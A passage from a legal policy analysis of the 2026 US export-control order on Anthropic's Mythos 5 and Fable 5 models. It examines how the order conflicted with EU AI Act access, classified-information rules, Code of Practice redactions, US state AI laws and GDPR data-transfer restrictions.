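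Section 4817 also requires interagency and public notice steps before the government identifies a technology as emerging. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had completed them. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because BIS does not handle "is informed" letters in the same way as licence applications. This explains how BIS issues letters, but it does not obviously answer the question about section 4817. If Commerce skipped steps that the section required, section 4817 was a weak ground for the order.

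The other provision was section 744.22 of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users, or for military intelligence purposes, in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela.

Section 744.22 fits the government's stated fear much better, but Lutnick applied it to every country and every foreign person, which Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented. The government could answer that a model can reach Chinese military intelligence through any country. That argument is reasonable for an unknown customer in a third country, but much less convincing for Anthropic's own employees or the staff of an allied government's testing institute, whose identities are easy to check.

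Both provisions also require an export, a re-export or a transfer. If letting someone use a model is none of these, neither provision supports the order's limits on remote access.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS's usual position is that remote use of software is not an export, as it set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the weights or the code.

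For foreign nationals inside the United States, the legal question is whether Anthropic "releases" technology to them, because only a release can be a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that ordinary use is not a release. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything. The essay also compares this use with software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, which computers run. The rule excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of effort.

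According to the essay, Commerce is likely to respond with an argument about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A user who sends enough prompts can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing so. Distillation is probably a more practical threat than the reconstruction of source code, so the comparison with software does not fully answer this argument. However, distillation takes a very large number of prompts, so the risk might justify limits on bulk use but is a poor reason to stop a regulator from running a test.

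Another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's individual replies could be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item they would help someone make.

Critics of the order also cite a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending at the end of June 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes propose bills to remove doubt, and courts tend to give unpassed bills little weight. The advisory opinions are better evidence because BIS wrote them. BIS narrowed its position in a November 2026 rule on remote computing power, but the rule does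 not cover people who send prompts to a model.

The objections are much weaker when someone gets access to the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that such access is probably a release of technology. Commerce could therefore have had good grounds for requiring a licence before Anthropic's foreign engineers worked directly with the weights, and the same would apply to Commission evaluators who asked to inspect them. A developer that ran its model on servers in Europe would also have to send the weights there, which is an export in the ordinary sense even if European users see only the model's replies.

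### Legion's lawsuit and the search for a general rule

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. Legion is an American company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. It told the court that losing the models had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, and said it would also seek an injunction.

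Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also cited a provision of US sanctions law that protects "informational materials" from control. That argument is less direct because the provision limits the president's emergency economic powers, which Lutnick had not relied on.

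The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The court then had no order to set aside, so it would probably treat the case as moot unless Legion could show that the government was likely to issue a similar order. The outcome of the lawsuit is unclear, and no court seems to have ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export.

No general rule appears to have settled the question either. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to write more rules on releases of frontier models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't take part, which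 makes the scheme look less voluntary.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. This is a practical problem for developers that deal with foreign regulators. They can check a published rule before agreeing to provide access, but an "is informed" letter can arrive without warning and take effect the same day.

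### Whether the order would have blocked the AI Office

The AI Office's staff are mostly EU citizens, and so foreign persons under US law. Lutnick's letter treated use through an API as requiring a licence. If the Commission had ordered API access to Mythos 5 under Article 92 of the EU AI Act while the letter was in force, Anthropic would have needed a US licence before it could comply. Appointing an American expert to do the testing might not have helped, because the Commission is itself an entity not incorporated in the United States.

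But the Commission could not issue such an order in June, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August, 33 days after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

| Period in 2026 | US licence needed for the AI Office to use Mythos 5 through an API? | Could the Commission demand access? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Yes | No |
| 26 to 30 June | Yes, unless the annex listed it, which is very unlikely | No |
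| 30 June to 1 August | No | No |
| From 2 August | No | Yes |

Anthropic therefore never faced contradictory legal orders from the two governments. If Commerce had sent the same letter in August, and the Commission had then demanded access, Anthropic could have faced an EU fine for refusing and US criminal penalties for agreeing. A licence would have let it avoid both, and the letter explained how to apply for one. The refusal of the British request suggests that an application to give the AI Office access would have had little chance in the first weeks.

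The licence requirement covered "the Mythos or Fable models" and did not mention documents describing them, so Anthropic could still have sent the AI Office a Model Report, test scores or an account of an incident, subject to the ordinary export rules on their contents. The Commission was already relying on such material. In late May, a Commission spokesperson said Anthropic had provided "extensive information" about the risks of Mythos, although nobody at the Commission could yet use the model, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

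Some arrangements would fall between sending a regulator a report and giving it access to a model. Suppose the Commission had sent Anthropic test questions, and the company's American staff had put them to Mythos 5 and returned the answers. No foreign person would have used the model, but Commerce might have objected that the Commission was using it through someone else. The order could also have delayed written answers to a regulator. Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June, so fewer people could have run any new tests the answers required.

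### The EU's response and ENISA's access

The Commission's first reaction was diplomatic. On 14 June it warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She also used the episode to argue that Europe should depend less on foreign technology. Later in June she told Bloomberg that she had raised the ban with the Trump administration and that EU officials were also talking to Anthropic (PYMNTS, *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*).

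In May, before the US order, the Commission had already suggested that it might compel access. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to LaCasse (2026), in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier was putting pressure on a company that had not yet granted access, so his statement doesn't show that the Commission would have insisted on access despite a US prohibition.

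The US government had influence over European access even before June. One of Bloomberg's sources said in late May that any decision to give the EU access would probably need US approval. White House officials had also recently rejected Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to several dozen more companies and organisations. A developer might find an informal objection like this hard to ignore. But it has no legal force, so a developer that defers to it cannot tell the Commission that US law prevented disclosure.

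ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to gain access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early use of Mythos. Accounts differ on what happened next. PYMNTS writes that ENISA received access at the start of June, and The Next Web lists it among the organisations that the US order cut off.

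The Commission's own account is different and more convincing. It said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). This agrees with Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, which reported in early June that the two sides were still negotiating how ENISA could use the model securely. The order probably interrupted these negotiations rather than taking away a tool that ENISA was already using.

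On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA did not yet have access to Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Anthropic's model.

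By then more than ten weeks had passed since Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the licence requirement explains only part of the delay. The security negotiations may explain the rest. Anthropic had also promised in June to work with the US government on releases of these models, and it is not clear whether the government had a role in deciding ENISA's access. ENISA works on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office would need its own agreement with Anthropic, or a formal decision under Article 92, to conduct its own evaluation of Mythos 5.

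## Classified information and the omissions that disclosure rules allow

An American developer can apply for a licence to send controlled technology to Brussels, but only the US government can decide to share its classified information with a foreign body. Little of a developer's own research is classified. Developers mostly acquire classified information by working with US agencies, and that work expanded in 2026.

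### How developers come to hold secrets

Government testing is one way that information about a frontier model can become classified. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing.

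In the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up the voluntary scheme for early government access to models, the president also told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could receive a classified assessment of its own model.

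Outsiders cannot tell which developers are taking part in the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not released the text in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The large companies had read it by then, but open-source developers had largely missed the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The NSA's deputy director also would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

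Defence work can also expose AI companies to classified information. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Staff who work on classified systems need security clearances and are not allowed to share classified information with colleagues who lack clearance. Those colleagues may include the compliance team that writes the company's Model Report, so the report can omit classified information that the team doesn't know about.

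### Classified information and Restricted Data

Executive Order 13526 sets the general US rules for classifying information. It defines three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do to national security (Information Security Oversight Office, National Archives, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). An authorised official must classify the information, and the order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A developer's own biology results do not become classified just because they are alarming, but results from a test that uses an agency's classified questions may well be classified.

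Unlike other classified information, some nuclear data is secret without an official having to mark it first, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this data "Restricted Data" and defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

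The US government has long argued that the rule covers work by private citizens who never had access to government secrets. Courts have barely tested this argument. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

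On the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a model that combined public facts into a new nuclear weapon design could produce Restricted Data, and the transcript would be classified as soon as it existed. No court appears to have applied the Act to a model's output, but the possibility gives developers a good reason to let the government test their models for nuclear risks. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no nuclear evaluations itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, tested the models and gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. This arrangement avoids much of the conflict with foreign regulators, because they cannot make Anthropic hand over details it never received.

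### Who can approve disclosure abroad

Most classified information can go to a foreign government only with the consent of the agency that classified it. Officials consider whether the recipient can protect it, usually under a security agreement between the governments. A company that holds classified information under a contract cannot authorize its release.

A developer that thinks an agency has classified something wrongly can challenge the decision if it holds the information lawfully. A panel of senior officials rules on appeals. However, the agency normally has 60 days to give its first answer, while the Code of Practice requires initial incident reports within two to fifteen days.

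Restricted Data is even harder to share. The Atomic Energy Act allows the US government to share some of it under agreements with another nation or a regional defence organisation, such as NATO. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which is neither, so it is very unlikely to qualify for weapons data. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will give a foreign nation an advantage can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

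### What the Code of Practice lets developers leave out

The Code has different rules on omissions for different documents.

| Measure | Material | Omissions the text allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Safety and security framework | None |
| 7.4 | Outside evaluators' reports | Whatever existing confidentiality obligations protect |
| 7.7 | Model Report | Redactions that national security laws require |
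| 9.2 | Serious incident reports | Redactions that other Union law requires |
| 10.1 | Further documentation, on request | None stated |
| 10.2 | Public summaries | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

A safety and security framework is a developer's general policy for managing systemic risk. Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers to give the AI Office "(unredacted)" access to the framework within five business days of its approval. The developer writes this high-level document itself, so it can usually leave secrets out. But it must explain the thresholds at which it considers a risk unacceptable, and whether and how governments influence its release decisions. A developer that adopted the NSA's classified threshold could not explain it to the AI Office.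 It would do better to set a separate threshold that it can disclose.

Model Reports are more likely to contain secrets because they include detailed test results. Measure 7.7 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows redactions if they are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The exception is not limited to European laws, so a US developer can redact classified information.

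The word "required" narrows the exception, because neither a White House official's request for discretion nor a confidentiality clause in a testing agreement is a law. Measure 7.4 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to include independent evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If CAISI counts as an independent evaluator, a developer could leave out CAISI's confidential report even if nothing in it was classified. However, the developer might still have to provide CAISI's results, because Measure 7.3 separately requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

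The AI Office can also use Measure 10.1, which has no redaction clause, to request a detailed description of the same evaluations. A signatory could reasonably reply that the exception in Measure 7.7 would be pointless if the AI Office could get the redacted passages this way.

### When an incident report contains US secrets

The Code and US secrecy law conflict most directly over incident reports. Measure 9.2 allows redactions only "to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law", which excludes US law. The Code does not explain why this rule is narrower than the one for Model Reports. The drafters may have been thinking of users' conversations, which EU data protection law covers, rather than military secrets.

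Suppose a US agency is testing a model with its safeguards off, using a classified method, and the model breaks into a European company's systems. The developer could not treat the unprotected version as a separate product, because the Code's definition of a model includes its most advanced versions with limited or no safeguards. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have five days to report the victim, the harm and the chain of events.

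The Code's timetable helps somewhat, because the initial report does not have to include the root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. The developer can add that analysis up to 60 days after resolving the incident, with updates at least every four weeks until then. The developer could therefore describe the harm promptly in general terms and ask the agency to approve wording for the rest.

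If the agency refused, the developer would have to leave the secret out, because disclosing it could be a crime, and would therefore depart from Measure 9.2. It could not easily invoke the exception for Model Reports here, because a recital of the Code preserves confidentiality obligations only "to the extent required by Union law". But departing from the Code does not automatically breach the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to report "relevant information" about serious incidents, and the developer could argue that its account of the harm, the timing and the repairs was enough.

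That argument would be stronger for a secret test location than for the technique that caused the break-in, because the AI Office might need to know the technique to judge whether a break-in could happen again. In either case, the developer should tell the AI Office that it has left something out and, if the agency agrees, name the law that prevents disclosure. If the developer hid the omission and repeated the incomplete account in response to a later formal request, the Commission could fine it for supplying misleading information.

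### Whether export controls are "national security laws"

Much of the sensitive material in a Model Report is not classified. Detailed biological transcripts, for example, may need an export licence even though no official has classified them. Whether a developer can redact them depends on what "national security laws" means in Measure 7.7. The Code's glossary does not define the phrase, and the Commission does not appear to have published guidance on it.

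The exception arguably covers export controls because they serve national security. Congress gave national security as a main reason for controls in the Export Control Reform Act, and the ITAR exist to keep military technology from potential enemies. The Code's drafters also wrote "national security laws", when "classified information" would have been the obvious choice if they had meant only state secrets. And if the exception did not cover export controls, a signatory without a licence would have to break either the Code or US criminal law, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

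There are good arguments for reading the exception narrowly. EU courts usually read exceptions to legal duties narrowly, and under the Code, signatories should interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A broad reading would deny the AI Office some of the evidence it most needs about biological weapons. It would also cover every country's laws, so a Chinese signatory could rely on Chinese security laws, which reach much further than US classification rules.

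The classification of export controls is also awkward for developers. The EAR give a reason for each control, and "national security" is only one of the possible reasons. Chemical and biological controls have a separate label, and BIS reports on them to Congress as foreign policy controls. The EU bases its export control regulation on its trade powers. The Commission could use these classifications to make a respectable argument that the controls aren't national security measures. The classifications shouldn't decide the question, though, since keeping pathogens from terrorists is plainly a security aim.

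The exception probably covers ITAR technical data and biological information for which the US government has refused a licence. It is much less likely to cover information for which the developer never sought a licence. Export controls usually prohibit disclosure without permission, so a redaction is hard to describe as "required" if the developer could have asked for permission and did not. A temporary redaction seems defensible while an application is pending. The Code also lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version, but a licence can take a month or more.

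### What the AI Act itself allows

The exception in Measure 7.7 does not limit the Commission's legal powers, because a voluntary code cannot remove a power that the AI Act gives the Commission. The Code's chairs call it a "voluntary tool", and its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission can therefore accept a redacted Model Report under the Code and still use Article 91 of the Act to request the missing passages. It would have to explain why it needed them to assess compliance, and the developer could point out that the Code had allowed the redactions.

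Article 91 has no exception for foreign secrets, and the exceptions elsewhere in the Act do not fill the gap:

- Article 2 excludes AI systems that people market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A commercial model does not qualify because an army also uses it. A version built only for a US agency and never offered in the EU has a better claim to be outside the Act.
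- Article 2 also preserves the member states' responsibility for their own national security. In a similar way, Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Neither provision gives this right to a company or to the United States.
- Article 78 requires the Commission to protect confidential information it receives, including national security interests and information classified under Union or national law. This governs how the Commission handles a document and does not entitle a developer to withhold it.

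A US developer that receives an Article 91 request for classified material therefore has to rely on a more general argument that another country's law prevents it from answering.

### Redactions in California and New York

The two American state laws have redaction clauses that look broader than the Code's. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents they publish if federal or state law requires it, or to protect US national security, public safety, trade secrets or their own cybersecurity. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The clause in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, part of the RAISE Act, is almost identical.

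Both clauses apply only when a developer "publishes" something. They cover the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must put on their websites, but not the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send confidentially to state officials.

The confidential filings contain much less detail than EU ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires an incident report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California's requirements are the same. A developer can usually write such a report without including secrets, although both states prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

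If a filing did require classified information, federal secrecy law would override the state's demand. California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. This exception could protect unclassified test results that a federal contract required the developer to keep confidential. New York's law has no such exception, so a developer there would need to base its refusal on a federal law, not just a contract.

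The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) replaced that text, leaving the state with less access. The new state office may still consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it does, it will need to decide whether they can redact those copies, because the current redaction clause covers only published versions.

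Neither California nor New York recognises foreign law as a reason for redaction. A French developer that removed French defence secrets from its published framework could not rely on French secrecy law or on France's national security. It would have to justify the redaction as protecting public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Those grounds would often apply, but they would not cover every military secret. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

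### Proxy tests

A developer may be able to avoid some of these conflicts by using a proxy test, an unclassified test that stands in for a secret one. Its questions cover public knowledge and skills close to those a weapons builder would need, but leave out the dangerous details. WMDP, a public benchmark released in 2024, works this way. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its creators removed sensitive and export-controlled information before publication.

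To check whether a proxy is reliable, officials with clearances could run both the proxy and the classified test on several models. If the models that did well on one also did well on the other, the developer could report the proxy scores abroad as evidence of the ability that the classified test measures. The NNSA has already used a related method to build safeguards. It gave Anthropic a list of warning signs of nuclear weapons work, at a classification level that the company's safety staff could see, and Anthropic used the list to develop a filter for suspicious conversations.

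A proxy score is weaker evidence than the classified result. A model can learn the answers to public questions during training, and its knowledge of textbook physics does not show whether the model could supply the secret steps in a weapon design. The comparison between the two tests may also be classified, since it reveals something about what the secret test contains. The AI Office would then have to trust the US government's assurance that the proxy works. Relying on that assurance fits poorly with the Code, under which developers are expected to show that their evaluations measure what a model would do outside the test.

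Proxy scores do not replace the classified results under the Code either, because Measure 7.3 covers all relevant results. A developer would still have to acknowledge the secret test in its Model Report, if US law allowed it, and redact the findings under Measure 7.7. The AI Office could then assess the proxy scores in place of the redacted findings. It could also commission its own tests from experts in France, who do not need American secrets to recognize a dangerous answer because France has its own nuclear weapons.

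## European data protection law and requests from inside and outside the EU

All developers hold information about their users, though few hold classified information. People tell chatbots their names, illnesses and employers, and a developer investigating an incident often has to start from those conversations. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed what companies may do with such information since 2018. It covers companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

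Test scores and descriptions of model architecture and security measures rarely contain personal data, so the GDPR has little effect on most of a Model Report. User conversations nearly always contain personal data, and many samples of training data do too, because developers collected much of it from public web pages. The rules for sharing this material depend largely on whether the requesting authority is in Brussels or outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

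### Sending conversations to the AI Office

A company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR before it collects, uses or discloses personal data. For compulsory reports, the natural choice is Article 6(1)(c), which allows processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. That obligation must come from EU or member state law. The AI Act creates such obligations in Article 55, which requires incident reports, and Article 91, which lets the AI Office request information.

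The legal basis is less certain when a developer volunteers material. A signatory of the Code of Practice can argue that its Model Report fulfils duties under the Act, but a log it shares in an informal dialogue may go beyond what any duty requires. The developer would then probably rely on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which covers its own or someone else's "legitimate interests" and requires it to weigh them against the interests of its users. Users can object to processing on that basis, but not to processing under a legal obligation. A developer sharing a large log is therefore safer if it asks the AI Office for a formal request.

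The rest of the GDPR still applies when a developer has a legal basis for disclosing personal data. Recital 10 of the AI Act, quoted in Recording Law's *EU AI Act and Data Privacy*, leaves existing data protection law in force. The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits disclosure to what the purpose requires. An Article 91 request must state its purpose, so the developer can check whether each item is needed. To find out how a model helped someone break into a network, the AI Office needs the prompts and replies, but not the user's name or payment details. To find out whether one person was behind several attacks, it also needs a consistent code for each account.

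The GDPR's minimisation principle can justify redacting unnecessary details from an incident report under the Code, but it doesn't entitle a developer to withhold what the AI Office needs. A developer that removes too much risks a fine for an incomplete answer. Developers could send excerpts, note what they have removed, and offer the rest on request. For training data, which can run to trillions of words, a sample or an inspection on the developer's own machines would usually be enough.

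Sensitive data is harder to share lawfully because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing information about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless a further exception applies. The most plausible exception is for a substantial public interest under EU law, but that law must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. The AI Act expressly permits some use of sensitive data to detect bias, but has no such clause for incident reports or information requests. The Commission could cite its duty of confidentiality under Article 78 of the Act as a safeguard. That argument is good enough for an excerpt that explains how someone came to harm, but would be difficult to extend to a month of all users' conversations. A separate rule for data about criminal offences also requires authorisation in EU or national law, and it could easily cover a log of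 a hacking attempt.

Once the data reaches the AI Office, a separate law applies, Regulation 2018/1725, which binds the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces it. The Commission needs its own legal basis under that regulation, normally its public task of supervising models, and must keep the data secure and delete it once it is no longer needed. The regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. In an opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, mentioned joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, due in 2026. Those guidelines could usefully cover sensitive data in incident reports.

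The GDPR's restrictions on transfers do not prevent developers from sending personal data directly to the AI Office in Brussels. Chapter V restricts sending personal data to a country outside the EEA or to an international organisation, and a Paris developer that uploads a log to Brussels does neither. An American developer may be subject to the GDPR because it serves Europeans, but Chapter V does not restrict it from sending their conversations from California to Brussels either. The one complication arises when data leaves the EEA before reaching the AI Office. If an Irish subsidiary sends its logs to its parent company in San Francisco so that staff there can write the report for the AI Office, that transfer needs a ground under Chapter V.

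### When a foreign authority asks for data in Europe

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a court or authority outside the EEA to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article applies "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", which raises the question of when a company may comply with an order that it is not legally required in the EU to obey.

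The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a two-step test for disclosing personal data to a foreign authority. The company needs a legal basis under Article 6 and then a ground for transfer under Chapter V. Neither the foreign request nor Article 48 supplies either one. The guidelines apply the test to any official request, whatever the authority calls it and whether or not refusal carries a penalty. They also cover every way of making data accessible, including letting an official in Sacramento or Beijing read a log on a screen.

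A standing duty to report, such as California's, does not fit Article 48 neatly, because no court or authority has made a decision addressed to the developer. But if the report contains personal data, sending it is still a transfer, and both steps of the test still apply.

Few of the usual legal bases for processing personal data support disclosure to a foreign authority. A company can rely on Article 6(1)(c), which covers legal obligations, only if an international agreement makes the foreign demand binding under European law. The EDPB knew of few agreements that let foreign authorities approach companies directly. Its one example, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, was not yet in force when the board adopted the guidelines in June 2025. If a treaty provides only for cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the authority to the competent national body.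 Consent is usually unsuitable where public authorities are exercising their powers, and the board rules out relying on a contract. That generally leaves legitimate interests, which the board accepts only "in exceptional circumstances". In one earlier case about foreign law enforcement, it concluded that people's rights outweighed a company's wish to avoid penalties.

A developer also has to check whether it handles the data on a customer's behalf. When a business uses a model through an API, the developer normally handles the conversations this way, as a "processor" under the GDPR. If it receives a foreign request, it must tell the customer without undue delay and should follow the customer's instructions. A processor may depart from those instructions when EU law requires it to, which puts the AI Office in a stronger position than a foreign regulator.

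At the second step, the easiest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Developers can then send data there without further safeguards. The decision for the United Kingdom covers public bodies as well as companies, so a French developer with a legal basis could send logs to the UK's AI Security Institute. Canada's decision covers only organisations under its commercial privacy law, and the American one covers only certain companies. China has no adequacy decision.

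If there is no adequacy decision, Article 46 allows transfers with "appropriate safeguards", such as a binding agreement between public authorities or standard contractual clauses, which are terms that the Commission has approved. A company can sign these clauses with a supplier, but a regulator is unlikely to accept European rules on the data in a contract with a company it supervises. An agreement between public authorities could work, but a developer cannot make one.

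The last resort is Article 49, a list of exceptions for specific situations. Four of them matter to developers:

- Explicit consent. The user must know about the risks of the transfer and be free to refuse, which is realistic for one cooperative witness and hopeless for ten thousand users.
- Important reasons of public interest. EU or national law must recognise the interest. In guidelines from 2018, the EDPB explained that it is not enough for a foreign investigation to serve a purpose that Europeans would also approve of.
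- Legal claims. The same guidelines accept that this exception can cover a company defending itself in an administrative investigation abroad. The mere possibility of future proceedings is insufficient.
- Compelling legitimate interests. This applies only if no other ground does, the transfer is not repetitive and it concerns a limited number of people. The developer must inform both them and its data protection authority.

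The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reads all the exceptions narrowly and treats them as mainly for occasional transfers. A developer might use one to report a single serious incident, but not to send a quarterly report full of user conversations.

Since most frontier developers are American, US authorities will often ask a parent company for data that its European subsidiary holds. Under the EDPB guidelines, Article 48 does not cover these requests, because the authority and the company it asks are in the same country. The subsidiary still needs both a legal basis for sending personal data to the parent and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. The second requirement is easier to meet here because the parent, unlike a government authority, may be covered by the US adequacy decision.

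In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company let staff in China view European users' data remotely without showing that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. TikTok appealed. The authority's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a Chinese AI developer whose European office gave conversation logs to a ministry in Beijing.

### The Data Privacy Framework after Latombe

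The adequacy decision for the United States is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes it as a self-certification system in which US companies publicly promise to follow its privacy principles. More than 3,700 organisations took part in November 2026. The EU's Court of Justice annulled both earlier arrangements, Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield, because of American surveillance law and the lack of remedies for Europeans.

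Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, tried to have the new framework annulled as well. He argued that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

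While the appeal was pending, a US ruling created another threat to the framework. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The privacy organisation noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the decision to be withdrawn (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. In August, noyb's founder, Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements, was preparing a new challenge.

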